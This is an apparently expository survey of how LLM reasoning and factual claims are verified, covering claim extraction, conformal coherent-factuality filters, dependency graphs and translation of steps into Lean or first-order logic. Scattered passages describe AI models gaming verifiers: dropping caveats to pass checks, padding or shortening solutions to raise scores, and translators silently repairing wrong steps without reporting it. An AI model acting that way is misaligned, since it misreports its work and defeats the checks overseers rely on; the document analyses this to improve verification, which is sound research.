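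Meng and colleagues also audited finished papers from five such systems. They checked whether the reported scores could be reproduced, whether the code broke the task's rules, whether it matched the method described in the paper, and whether the references existed. Unlike the standard, the audit didn't test whether a reference supported the text that cited it. In the worst case, 42 of one system's 201 references matched no real publication. Another system had three references counted as hallucinated, all of them to the same real 2013 paper, listed under the informal title "SGD with Momentum". FacTool's exact title match would presumably reject them too, although a reader could probably still find the paper.

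Numbers were easier to check because the writing program tags each one with the log line it came from. The verifier extracted 639 numerical claims and matched 627 of them to the log. Of the other 12, at most four were real mismatches and most were extraction errors, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", which describes the hardware, and a subscript, k − 1, which the verifier read as the number −1.

### Adding inferences and causes

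*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider definition. Its extraction prompt covers factual statements, reasoning steps and logical inferences, calculations, causal claims, and references to concepts or rules. This wider definition is a reason to keep the "because" in the invented sentence about mercury and lead. The assumption about Kylar's total cost would count as a reasoning step.

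A small model, Tulu3.1-8B, extracts the claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labels each one as correct, incorrect or not verifiable. It receives the question and the full answer but has no search engine, so its labels depend on its own knowledge and reasoning. The "not verifiable" label covers opinions and claims that need outside information.

The extractor is one part of a study about something else: whether the justification that a model gives for an answer helps a reader tell if the answer is right. Zhu and colleagues first showed raters a question and a bare answer, then the same answer with its justification. They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged the bare answer correctly. Their score, v_bal, is the average across the four groups of the share that raters judged correctly once they had the justification. A score of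 0.5 is chance. Here are two of the seven models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

| Group of answers | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and accepted without the justification | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Wrong, and rejected without the justification | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Right, but rejected without the justification | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Right, and accepted without the justification | 0.89 | 1.00 |
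| v_bal | 0.65 | 0.56 |

DeepSeek-V3 answered 83% of the questions correctly and OLMo2-7B only 56%, but DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers were far more convincing. Of the wrong answers that raters rejected when shown the answer alone, they still rejected only 28% after reading DeepSeek-V3's justification. Part of this drop may come from the set-up, since raters could reason in writing before judging the answer alone but had to judge the justified answer immediately.

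The raters were three inexpensive language models. To check them, Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge 40 answers to competition maths problems. Agreement between models and students was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students did slightly worse with justifications (80.9%) than without them (83.6%).

The study concludes that neither larger models nor post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training, reliably improves v_bal. This overstates the results for post-training, since v_bal rose by 0.05 to 0.13 in all eight comparisons between a base model and its final version. But the detailed results show that the rise came from right answers, and that wrong answers became no easier to spot on average.

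Rewriting the justification in a clearer style and adding hedges where the model's confidence was lower both gave mixed results. Adding the verdicts on extracted claims worked better. Tulu rewrote each justification with a visible note next to every claim that Claude had labelled incorrect or not verifiable. Across three small models, this raised v_bal by 0.045 to 0.086 on MMLU and by 0.026 to 0.069 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from splitting the answer into claims. Claude is much stronger than the models it was checking and was given the question, so the gain may have come from its ability to answer the question correctly.

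Zhu and colleagues didn't use the claim-checking method as a training reward or run it on their two maths benchmarks, where inferences and calculations make up most of an answer. So the wider definition is untested on problems like Kylar's. For maths they used a different method, in which Tulu compares an answer with other attempts at the same question and rewrites the justification to point out disagreements. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083. Like FacTool's vote on code, this method depends on the attempts disagreeing, so it is likely to miss a mistake they all make.

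## Reasoning chains: claims that depend on earlier claims

In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, a team from the University of Pennsylvania and IBM argues that checking claims one at a time suits biographies but not reasoning, where a step's correctness depends on the steps before it. The team also tried to map which claims depend on which in FActScore's biographies, but the maps made no sense and some were circular.

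The standard proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it, shows the problem. The proof supposes the opposite, that √2 = p/q with the fraction in lowest terms, and continues:

1. p² = 2q².
2. So p² is even.
3. So p is even, and p = 2r for some whole number r.
4. So 4r² = 2q², which gives q² = 2r², and q is even too.
5. But then 2 divides both p and q, so the fraction was not in lowest terms.
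6. So √2 is irrational.

Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) point out in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* that "p² is even" is valid only if "p² = 2q²" stays in the proof. Alone, it is neither true nor false, because p could be any whole number. Rewriting claims to be self-contained helps with biographies but backfires here. A self-contained version of step 1 would be "there are positive whole numbers p and q such that p² = 2q²", which is false, and the proof works by deriving a contradiction from it.

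The conclusion, by contrast, is true and easy to look up, so a verifier with a search engine would pass it even if steps 1 to 5 were wrong. The Pennsylvania team therefore lets what counts as accepted knowledge depend on the question. A solver can usually take the irrationality of √2 as known, but not when the question asks for a proof of it.

### What a claim may rest on

Coherent factuality is a property of an ordered list of claims. Let X be the question and C the accepted knowledge, for example the contents of a textbook. The list y₁, …, yₙ is coherently factual if, for every i from 1 to n,

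yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X and C.

This definition excludes false claims, because only true statements follow from true ones. It also excludes a true claim if a step it depends on is missing or comes later. Removing claims from the end of a coherent list always leaves a coherent list, but removing one from the middle may not. Proofs by contradiction need care because they start from a false supposition. The lines of the √2 proof fit the definition only if a reader takes each one as "if √2 = p/q, then …".

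A dependency graph shows which claims can be removed safely. Each claim is a node, with arrows pointing to it from its premises. A claim's ancestors are its premises, their premises and so on back to the start. In the main experiments, GPT-4o drew the graph from a numbered list of claims. The prompt includes instructions to draw arrows between wrong claims too, with an example solution that factors x² + 2x + 15 incorrectly. The correction in the prompt, (x − 3)(x + 5), is also wrong, but this doesn't affect the graph, which records only how claims depend on each other.

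### The slope problem

In the coordinate problem from the first section, the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) lie on a straight line, and the task is to find p + q. The table lists the model's claims and their premises. The risk scores are invented, and a higher score means the claim is more likely to be wrong.

| No. | Claim | Premises | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slope is −3/2 | none | 0.0 |
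| 2 | The slope is also −9/(p − 2) | none | 0.6 |
| 3 | So −3/2 = −9/(p − 2) | 1, 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | p = 8 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | The slope is also (q + 5)/11 | none | 0.2 |
| 6 | So −3/2 = (q + 5)/11 | 1, 5 | 0.2 |
| 7 | q = −16.5 (wrong) | 6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | p + q = −8.5 (wrong) | 4, 7 | 1.0 |

Each claim's risk score is based on five more answers from GPT-4 to the same question. The more of those answers support the claim, the lower its score.

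An earlier method by Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto deletes every claim whose risk exceeds a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would keep claims 1, 3, 5 and 6. All four are true, but claim 3 gives the slope as −9/(p − 2) with no explanation of where that expression came from. This result matches the independently filtered output that the Pennsylvania team shows for the problem.

The team's own filter also deletes any claim that has had an ancestor deleted. At 0.5, it would remove claim 3 along with claim 2. At 0.7, it keeps both, which gives the coherent output the team shows, consisting of claims 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. (An appendix repeats the example with the two outputs apparently swapped.) The filter drops the true claim p = 8, but none of the remaining claims depend on it.

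Neither output answers the question. The correct sum is −13.5, and a filter can delete a wrong value for q but can't replace it.

### Choosing the cut-off

Split conformal prediction is a statistical method that can set the cut-off so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. It uses a calibration set, which is a separate set of answers that people have already checked.

For each calibration answer, a program raises the cut-off until the filtered answer first contains an unsupported claim. That cut-off is the answer's tolerance. With the invented scores, the slope answer's tolerance is 0.8, the cut-off at which the wrong value of q is included.

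Suppose there are 50 calibration answers, as in the team's experiments, and the target error rate is 10%. The program sorts the 50 tolerances from lowest to highest and sets the cut-off just below the fifth lowest. A new answer's tolerance is unknown, but if its question comes from the same source as the other 50, the tolerance is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions in the sorted list. The filter lets an error through only if the tolerance falls in one of the lowest five positions, which has a 5/51, or 9.8%, chance of happening.

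In general, with n calibration answers and a target error rate α, the cut-off goes just below the k-th lowest tolerance, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The chance of an error is then at most k/(n + 1), which is never more than α. With 50 answers and a 1% target, k is zero, so the filter has to delete everything to be safe.

"90% factuality" here means that nine out of ten filtered answers contain no unsupported claims. This is much stricter than a factual precision of 0.9, since an answer with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim counts as a failure. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it gives no assurance about any particular answer. Because an empty answer contains no errors, the error rate means little unless the share of claims the filter keeps is also reported.

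### Results on MATH and FELM

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* reports tests on competition problems from the MATH dataset and word problems from the FELM dataset. GPT-4 wrote the MATH answers and split them into claims. Annotators judged whether each claim would be true if its ancestors in the graph were true. For MATH, they also judged whole sets of claims without relying on the graph, which took more work.

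On MATH, the filter stayed within the predicted bounds at every target level, even when the team set the cut-off with the lower-effort labels and tested it against the direct ones. It kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% factuality ("80% or more" in the abstract) and nearly 90% at 85% factuality. On FELM, the achieved rates were slightly off target, which the team suspects was due to faulty graphs or the lack of direct labels.

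Results were clearly worse without the graph. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which ignores it, missed its targets for coherent factuality on MATH and fell short at every level on FELM. A graph in which each claim depends on the one before it kept fewer claims than the GPT-4o graphs at most levels on MATH, because deleting one claim deletes every claim after it. It did better on FELM, where the solutions are closer to linear.

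Coherent fragments were also more useful as a starting point for a second attempt. GPT's answers contained errors on 28% of the questions when it had no fragment to start from. With fragments filtered at a 5% target, the error rate fell to 10% for coherent fragments but only to 26% for independently filtered ones. Independently filtered fragments helped less because they could lose steps that later steps relied on. In a compound-interest problem, one such fragment kept a line about substituting values into "the formula" but omitted the formula itself.

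Filtering for coherence can remove a correct answer, though. For a question about where a square root is defined, the coherent filter kept a step that the independent filter skipped, but it removed the correct answer, 11/2, which the independent filter kept. Overall, at a 10% target, 64% of the coherent filter's error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same rate as for independent filtering.

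### What the definition leaves open

The team defines a claim as "an atomic proposition" but doesn't say where one claim ends and the next begins. They deliberately leave "deducible" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need several lines of explanation for a schoolchild. Two careful annotators could therefore disagree about the same chain, and the statistical guarantee holds only relative to the judgements of whoever labelled the calibration set.

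The graph is another source of error. The team compared ten graphs by GPT-4o with hand-drawn ones. All ten of GPT-4o's graphs were valid, and they differed from the hand-drawn versions by an average of 1.8 edits. Only four of ten graphs by Llama 3.1 70B, a freely available model, were valid. GPT-4o also struggled with longer answers, where a dependency graph would be most useful.

Coherent factuality doesn't require relevance either. The slope solution could include a correct statement about prime numbers and still meet the definition. The team found this harmless because the models always tried to answer the question. That might change if the share of coherent claims became a training reward, since a model could then be rewarded for adding true claims that don't help with the answer.

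### Original errors and inherited ones

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) use a dependency graph to find where a solution first went wrong, rather than to filter out the faulty part. Their method, PARC, finds the smallest set of earlier steps that a verifier needs to check each step, and shows the verifier only those. The idea is that unrelated steps distract the verifier.

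The verifier first checks the step by itself for a mathematical error, then checks it for a logical conflict with the premises. A program then follows the arrows through the graph and marks a step as an "accumulation error", or inherited error, if it passes both checks but rests on a faulty premise. In the slope problem, q = −16.5 is an original error and p + q = −8.5 is an inherited one, because the addition is correct.

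Some other methods discard everything after the first mistake. If the model had worked out q before p, they would have discarded its correct derivation of p = 8. PARC would keep it, since p doesn't depend on q. A scoring method for science derivations has to specify separately how much to penalize the inherited error in the sum.

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built PERL, a set of 607 solutions to problems from four maths collections. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 417 of them, of which 203 were correct and 214 were wrong. GPT-4o made the other 190 by planting an error in a correct solution and adjusting the later steps to match. The solutions contain 764 steps with original errors and 741 with inherited ones, so a checker that can't recognise inherited errors misclassifies about half of the faulty steps.

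OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the premises in four and with the error labels in five. The labels are good enough for comparing methods, but small differences between methods remain in doubt.

The table shows how often two verifiers correctly classified steps in Llama's wrong solutions to GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. In the premises-only rows, each verifier had to find the premises itself.

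| Verifier and what it saw | Correct steps | Original errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The largest gain is on inherited errors, but the comparison is biased in PARC's favour. The baseline verifier saw all earlier steps and had to recognise inherited errors itself, whereas in PARC a program identifies them from the graph. A fairer baseline would have combined the same program with the ordinary verdicts. The gain on original errors is better evidence that showing the verifier fewer steps helps, but for GPT-4o it was only 7 percentage points.

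Across the four collections, Mukherjee and colleagues report overall gains of 6 to 16 points, but small models didn't always benefit. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate overall, and its accuracy on fully correct solutions fell from 91% to 51%. The graph probably makes this worse, because when the verifier wrongly flags a step, every step that depends on it is counted as an inherited error. Similarly, if the verifier misses an original error, the steps that depend on it can all pass. If PARC were used as a reward, its mistakes would therefore come in clusters, and a long solution could lose most of its credit because of one wrong verdict.

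Planted errors were easier to find than real ones, so a verifier tested only on planted errors will seem more accurate than it is. Given only each step's premises, GPT-4o classified 87% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with planted errors, compared with 65% in solutions where Llama had made its own mistakes.

### Whether later steps use a claim

PARC and the coherent filter trace a claim back to its support, while *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) checks whether later steps use it. The paper calls a solution "logically closed" if every step before the final answer serves as a premise for a later one, and "perfect reasoning" if the answer is also correct. A stray remark about prime numbers would keep a solution from being logically closed, so the measure catches some of the irrelevant claims that coherent factuality allows. It assumes that each step is correct, so finding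 errors requires other tools.

On the 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 52.4% of problems correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 26.5%. Their rates of perfect reasoning were almost identical, at 17.0% and 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that search (trying different routes) raises accuracy but leaves the underlying reasoning ability much the same.

Their example suggests a less dramatic explanation. In a correct 33-step solution to a geometry problem, eight steps had no listed connection to the answer. Two stated the order of points on a line, which later steps used without citing it. Four were extra comments. The other two belonged to a method the model abandoned shortly before the end, when it switched to coordinates. The solution is untidy, but only the two abandoned steps suggest that the model was searching for a method.

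All of this depends on the graphs being right, and Zhang and colleagues found a neat way to check them with code. They had built 2,894 model solutions with graphs and drew 50 at random. People rewrote the steps as lines of Python using SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. One problem concerns Natascha, who cycles three times as fast as she runs. Step 1 gives the number 3 and step 4 names her running speed r, so her cycling speed in step 5 becomes

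`step_5 = step_1 * step_4`

Because this line uses the variables from steps 1 and 4, the graph should contain arrows from both to step 5. Running the program also shows whether the calculations work. The code and the graph agreed for 49 of the 50 solutions. The exception linked "Lauren plays basketball with her friends" to the number of baskets she made, although that number doesn't depend on the statement.

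This check is more objective than asking another model whether an arrow looks right, but it isn't fully independent. The printed program lists the expected premises in a comment above each line, so the person writing the code may have followed them. Some steps, such as a plan to count all arrangements and subtract the invalid ones, had no equivalent in code, so people judged them by eye. The check tests mainly whether the arrows are in the right place, whereas other systems translate steps into logic or code to test whether a conclusion follows.

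Zhang and colleagues suggest logical closure as a reward for reinforcement learning but haven't tried it. In their main set-up, the model lists the premises of its own steps, so a model in training could close any solution by citing every unused step in the last line. It could also write less, since shorter solutions have fewer steps to leave unused. Having a separate model draw the graph would make false citations harder. When the team tried this on GPT-4.1's solutions, the overall score barely changed, but nobody had trained GPT-4.1 to exploit the score.

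### Training the filter

The coherent filter depends on accurate risk scores, and repetition is a weak basis for them. Hittesdorf and colleagues tested the original filter on 202 MATH problems with solutions by GPT-5-mini, averaging 7.3 claims each. Before filtering, 81% of the solutions were fully correct. To raise that to about 90%, the filter had to delete more than half of all claims.

Their remedy is to learn the risk scores from labelled examples. The obstacle is that training works by small adjustments, and a hard cut-off hides their effect. With a cut-off of 0.5, lowering a claim's risk from 0.45 to 0.44 changes nothing. During training, Hittesdorf and colleagues therefore replace "keep or delete" with a probability of keeping the claim,

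p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(τ − r)/T))

where r is the claim's risk, τ the cut-off and T a setting for how sharp the boundary is. For a claim with risk 0.4 and a cut-off of 0.5, p is 0.73 when T is 0.1 and almost exactly 1 when T is 0.01.

The rule about ancestors also needs a smooth version, so the method takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for the claim and its ancestors. A single doubtful ancestor therefore lowers the claim's score. With equal weights, a claim with probability 0.9 whose only ancestor has probability 0.01 gets a score of about 0.09.

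Training then runs the whole procedure repeatedly, choosing a cut-off on some examples and filtering others, and adjusts the scores to keep as many true claims as possible. Afterwards, the learned scores go into the original filter with its hard cut-off, so the conformal guarantee still applies. Here are the results on MATH, averaged over 20 splits of the data:

| Target error rate | Claims kept, original scores | Claims kept, learned scores | Actual error rate, learned scores |
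|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.73 | 1.76 | 3.5% |
| 5% | 1.44 | 2.31 | 4.5% |
| 8% | 2.31 | 3.69 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 5.99 | 10.4% |

The gains are large, but at 95% reliability a reader still gets only about two claims per solution. On FELM, the learned scores kept slightly more claims at a 10% target (71% against 69%) but fewer at 8% (53% against 61%), where they were also more conservative than the target required. On MATH, learning without the graph kept fewer claims than the simple repetition scores did.

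Two cases show how judging claims by repetition can fail. One solution used Vieta's formulas, which give the sum and product of an equation's roots without solving it. All 12 claims were correct, but GPT-5-mini rarely used this method in new attempts, so the original filter deleted them all. With learned scores, the filter kept nine. In the other case, an invalid claim that "the integer represented by the input is greater than 0" appeared in every new attempt. The original filter kept it and the other six claims in a meaningless solution, while the trained filter rejected all seven. Repetition fails here for the same reason that FacTool's vote on code does.

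The learned scores depend mostly on the structure of a solution. On MATH, the most influential features were how well a claim connects to others in the graph and how late it appears. In the Vieta solution, 0.78 of the eighth claim's total score of 2.66 came from its position alone. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that the scores may therefore fail on reasoning that is well structured but wrong.

Only the filter was trained, and the model that writes the solutions was left unchanged. If that model were rewarded with the learned scores, it could raise its scores by adding early steps and linking claims more densely. The conformal guarantee wouldn't protect against this, because it holds only while new solutions resemble the calibration set, and training the model would change the solutions it writes.

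## Reasoning steps translated into logic and code

The coherent filter and PARC use a dependency graph to decide which claims belong together, but a person or a language model still judges whether one claim follows from another. In other systems, a language model instead translates each step into a formal language, and a solver or proof checker tests the translation.

### Charlie's benefits, step by step

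*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, usually written VeriCoT, for reasoning outside maths and code. Its running example asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. A source document states that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The model answers in four steps:

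1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
4. So Charlie qualifies in 2023.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments, translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for objects, their properties and the relations between them. Step 2 becomes

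age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

The first attempt at this translation fails because the vocabulary after step 1 has terms for birth years and for who lives with whom, but none for age. The model adds a term for age and tries again. If it still can't express a step after three rounds, VeriCoT labels the step "untranslatable".

A solver called Z3 then checks the formula against everything VeriCoT has accepted so far. The step follows if it must be true whenever all the accepted statements are true. If it can't be true alongside them, VeriCoT labels it a "contradiction". Otherwise the step is possible but unsupported, and VeriCoT prompts the language model for a missing premise.

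The model finds the premise for step 1 in the question, which gives the same facts. Step 2 needs the common knowledge that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Z3 can then derive the step, since 2023 − 2005 = 18. Step 3 relies on the source document, whose limit of 21 covers everyone aged 18 or younger. Step 4 follows from the other three with no new premise.

VeriCoT labels a step "ungrounded" if no premise makes it follow. Step 3 would get this label if the document contained no such rule. A last step saying that Charlie doesn't qualify would be a contradiction. Feng and colleagues also call "Charlie is at most 15" a contradiction, but by their own definitions it should be ungrounded, because a rule that puts Charlie's age at 18 or less doesn't exclude 15. The step would be a contradiction only if the model also supplied a minimum age.

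Z3 checks only how the formulas relate to each other. The language model writes the formulas and proposes the premises. In an optional last stage, it also judges the premises, checking those from a document against the text and deciding whether common-knowledge ones are acceptable. This stage matters because Z3 can miss a false premise. Suppose an explanation says that mercury is liquid at room temperature because it is denser than lead. A model looking for a missing premise could offer "every metal denser than lead is liquid at room temperature", and the conclusion would then follow. Z3 would detect a problem only if the premise contradicted something VeriCoT had already accepted, such as a statement that gold is denser than lead and solid at room temperature. In the tests, the judge accepted 84% to 93% of common-knowledge premises, but these rates rest on a language model's judgment.

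### How often a passed chain is right

The tests covered 400 questions from ProofWriter, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ, and 367 tax-law questions from SARA. ProofWriter's questions are about small invented worlds with their own facts and rules. A reasoning chain passed only if every step passed. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers among failed chains |
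|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

A pass is a good sign that the answer is right on ProofWriter, but it is very weak evidence on BioASQ, because failed chains there reached the right answer almost as often as chains that passed. Only about 86 BioASQ chains passed, so the difference could be chance.

These figures also measure only the final answer, which can be right by accident. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives a ProofWriter example in which GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the correct conclusion even though two of its steps added unsupported information and a third contradicted the premises.

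A chain passes only if every step has a translation, so the share of chains that VeriCoT could translate in full is at least as high as the pass rate. The most common failure was an ungrounded step, not a failed translation. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for missing premises, at most 3.3% of chains passed on any dataset.

VeriCoT's examples of failed steps vary in seriousness. In a BioASQ answer, the model said that certain cell channels let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, then concluded that they could carry large therapeutic molecules, which are heavier than that. Z3 found the contradiction. In a ProofWriter answer, a mouse eats a tiger, and the model added that no other eating takes place. VeriCoT labeled this claim ungrounded. The claim was false, because the question also states that the rabbit eats the dog, but VeriCoT hadn't collected that fact as a premise.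 A SARA answer failed because it mentioned that there "might be jurisdictional implications", which the translator couldn't express. The model passed on its second attempt by deleting the remark.

Because of this last case, a model could learn to drop its caveats if the verdict is used as a reward. When Feng and colleagues showed the model its errors and let it revise, pass rates rose by 8 to 15 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about one point on the biomedical and legal questions and fell by nearly two on ProofWriter.

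Training gave a similar result. Selecting training examples with VeriCoT seems to improve accuracy a little, but training a model to pass its checks mostly raises the pass rate. Feng and colleagues first trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Claude's reasoning. Using only chains that had passed, instead of random ones, raised its accuracy from 47.3% to 51.1% on ProofWriter and from 78.5% to 79.7% on BioASQ. They then trained it to prefer passing chains to failing ones, which raised its pass rate by about four points on each dataset but changed its accuracy by less than one.

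### A different check for each type of step

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates reasoning into something closer to a computer program. Each step lists its premises and has one of four types:

| Type | Content | Check |
|---|---|---|
| COMPUTE | An assignment, such as x = 2 * 15 | A program evaluates the expression and compares the result with the stated value |
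| ASSUME | A premise taken from the problem | A language model judges whether it fits the problem |
| DEDUCE | An inference under a named rule | A language model judges whether the claim follows by that rule |
| CONCLUDE | The final answer | A language model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims |

A program also confirms that every step cites only earlier ones. If a condition of the problem can be written as an expression, such as that a robot must avoid a certain square, the program tests it after each step.

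Unlike VeriCoT, VeryTrace therefore leaves most of the logic to a language model. In the example of Kylar's glasses, the COMPUTE checks would pass, and a language model would have to catch the false assumption about the total cost, which would be an ASSUME or DEDUCE step.

Even a COMPUTE check depends on the translation. In the slope problem, the model wrongly derived q = −16.5 from (q + 5)/11 = −3/2. If the translator writes `q = -3/2 * 11 - 5`, the program gets −21.5 and reports the error. If it copies the model's mistake and writes `q = -3/2 * 11`, the program gets −16.5 and accepts the wrong step.

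Every step gets a type, because an inference that fits no other rule can go under "direct deduction". The share of checks done by a program is therefore more informative than the share of steps that get a type. On the 2025 AIME, a program did 81% of the checks on computations and 11% of those on the problem's conditions. On CLUTRR, which asks how the people in a story are related, it did 3% and 1%.

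Zhong and colleagues use the verdicts to have a model correct its answer up to five times. With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking as both solver and checker, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 90.0% on AIME, from 60.3% to 89.3% on robot planning, and from 36.0% to 70.0% on CLUTRR. The AIME gain disappeared when a language model replaced the program in the arithmetic and condition checks. This is weak evidence that the program matters, because the gain was only two problems out of 30. On CLUTRR, a simpler method in which the model writes its own checking questions did about as well (70.3%).

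The checker was also tested on its own, on maths solutions in which people had marked the errors. Of the solutions it accepted, 89.5% were free of errors. It accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. This is better evidence than VeriCoT's figures because the test covered the reasoning as well as the answer. However, the solutions were for school word problems, where much of the reasoning is arithmetic.

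### Training a model to write checkable steps

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) train a model to write the formal version itself instead of translating a finished answer. Their method, PRoSFI, uses formulas in the notation of Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs).

One problem gives these premises, each in both English and Lean:

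- h₁: If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
- h₃: Hattie has moral courage.
- h₄: Everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles.

The model has to decide whether "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true. It reasons in ordinary prose and then writes a list of inferences. Each entry has a label, the premises used, a conclusion as a formula, and the name of a logical rule. The first entry uses h₃ and h₄ to derive that Hattie stands up for her principles. The second uses that result and h₁ to show that the statement is false. An entry may cite at most four premises, which keeps the steps small. An automated prover then tests whether each conclusion follows from its cited premises.

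The reward is 1 if the answer is right and the prover verifies every step, and 0.3 if the answer is right but any step fails. A wrong answer in the correct format gets 0.1, and anything else gets 0. Extra steps can't raise the reward, because it depends only on whether all of them pass. Training uses the group comparison from the first section, so a right answer with a faulty step scores lower than a right answer without one.

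The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and 769 training problems from ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles with formal versions. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was sound, meaning that the answer was right and every step was valid.

| What the reward depended on | Right answers, hard puzzles | Sound, hard puzzles | Right answers, extra-hard puzzles | Sound, extra-hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
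| The answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI's list of steps | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Rewarding only the answer produced a model that usually reached the right answer through bad reasoning. In one case it inferred "selfless" from "not self-centered", which none of the premises allowed. Writing complete Lean proofs was too hard for a model of this size, and only 14% of its outputs on the hard puzzles earned the full reward. PRoSFI greatly improved the reasoning with no loss of accuracy. It also worked on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On puzzles with eight characters, the share of sound answers rose from 48% to 81%.

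Chen, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that a full reward doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The prover tests only the list, and the prose above it may contain steps that the list leaves out. When they read ten of the trained model's outputs, they found an invalid deduction in five, compared with eight of ten from the model rewarded only for answers. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the training reduces invalid deductions without eliminating them.

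ProverQA also supplies every premise of its puzzles as a formula, so PRoSFI's model never has to do the hardest step, translating ambiguous sentences into logic, as it would with a tax code or a biology paper.

### When the translation is wrong

The main objection to all these systems is that the program tests the translation and not the original step, so a bad translation can make a correct step fail or a wrong one pass. *Safe* (2025), which checks maths answers step by step in Lean, adds that a correct step with a good translation can also fail because the prover stops before finding a proof.

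A small change in a formula can make it an unfaithful translation. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its edges.) Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. One leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes it false. Another swaps "there is an x such that for every y" for "for every y there is an x", which is trivially true because x can equal y. A prover could prove that version, but the proof wouldn't establish the theorem. The faithful version includes the condition that the set isn't empty, which the English sentence doesn't mention, so a word-for-word translation would be wrong.

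The translator may also repair a mistake without reporting it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One bound in the written paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. The Lean proof establishes the theorem but doesn't certify each argument in the paper.

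A silent repair hides the error from someone grading a chain of reasoning, though it is harmless to someone checking whether a theorem is true. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested for such repairs with 12,784 steps from correct maths solutions, each paired with a copy that a language model had altered to make it wrong. If a prover could prove the translation of a wrong step, the translator had repaired it. One altered step involved the equation 3ˣ = 5. A translator called Kimina declared x to be a whole number, which makes the equation impossible, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption.

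All four specialised translators often repaired wrong steps. Goedel, which did best on correct steps, repaired wrong ones most often on three of the four maths collections. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake much less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialised models learned to repair steps in training, which rewards Lean code that can be proved.

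The best measurement of translation errors in ordinary people's reasoning comes from *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks university students' proofs. Experts found it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Errors were about ten times as common on incorrect steps, where they do the most damage. Many of these arose because the student's mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, produced code that wouldn't compile, and the translator kept editing the code until it did. Among faithfully translated steps, LeanSide wrongly failed 4% of the correct ones and passed an incorrect one in just one edge case.

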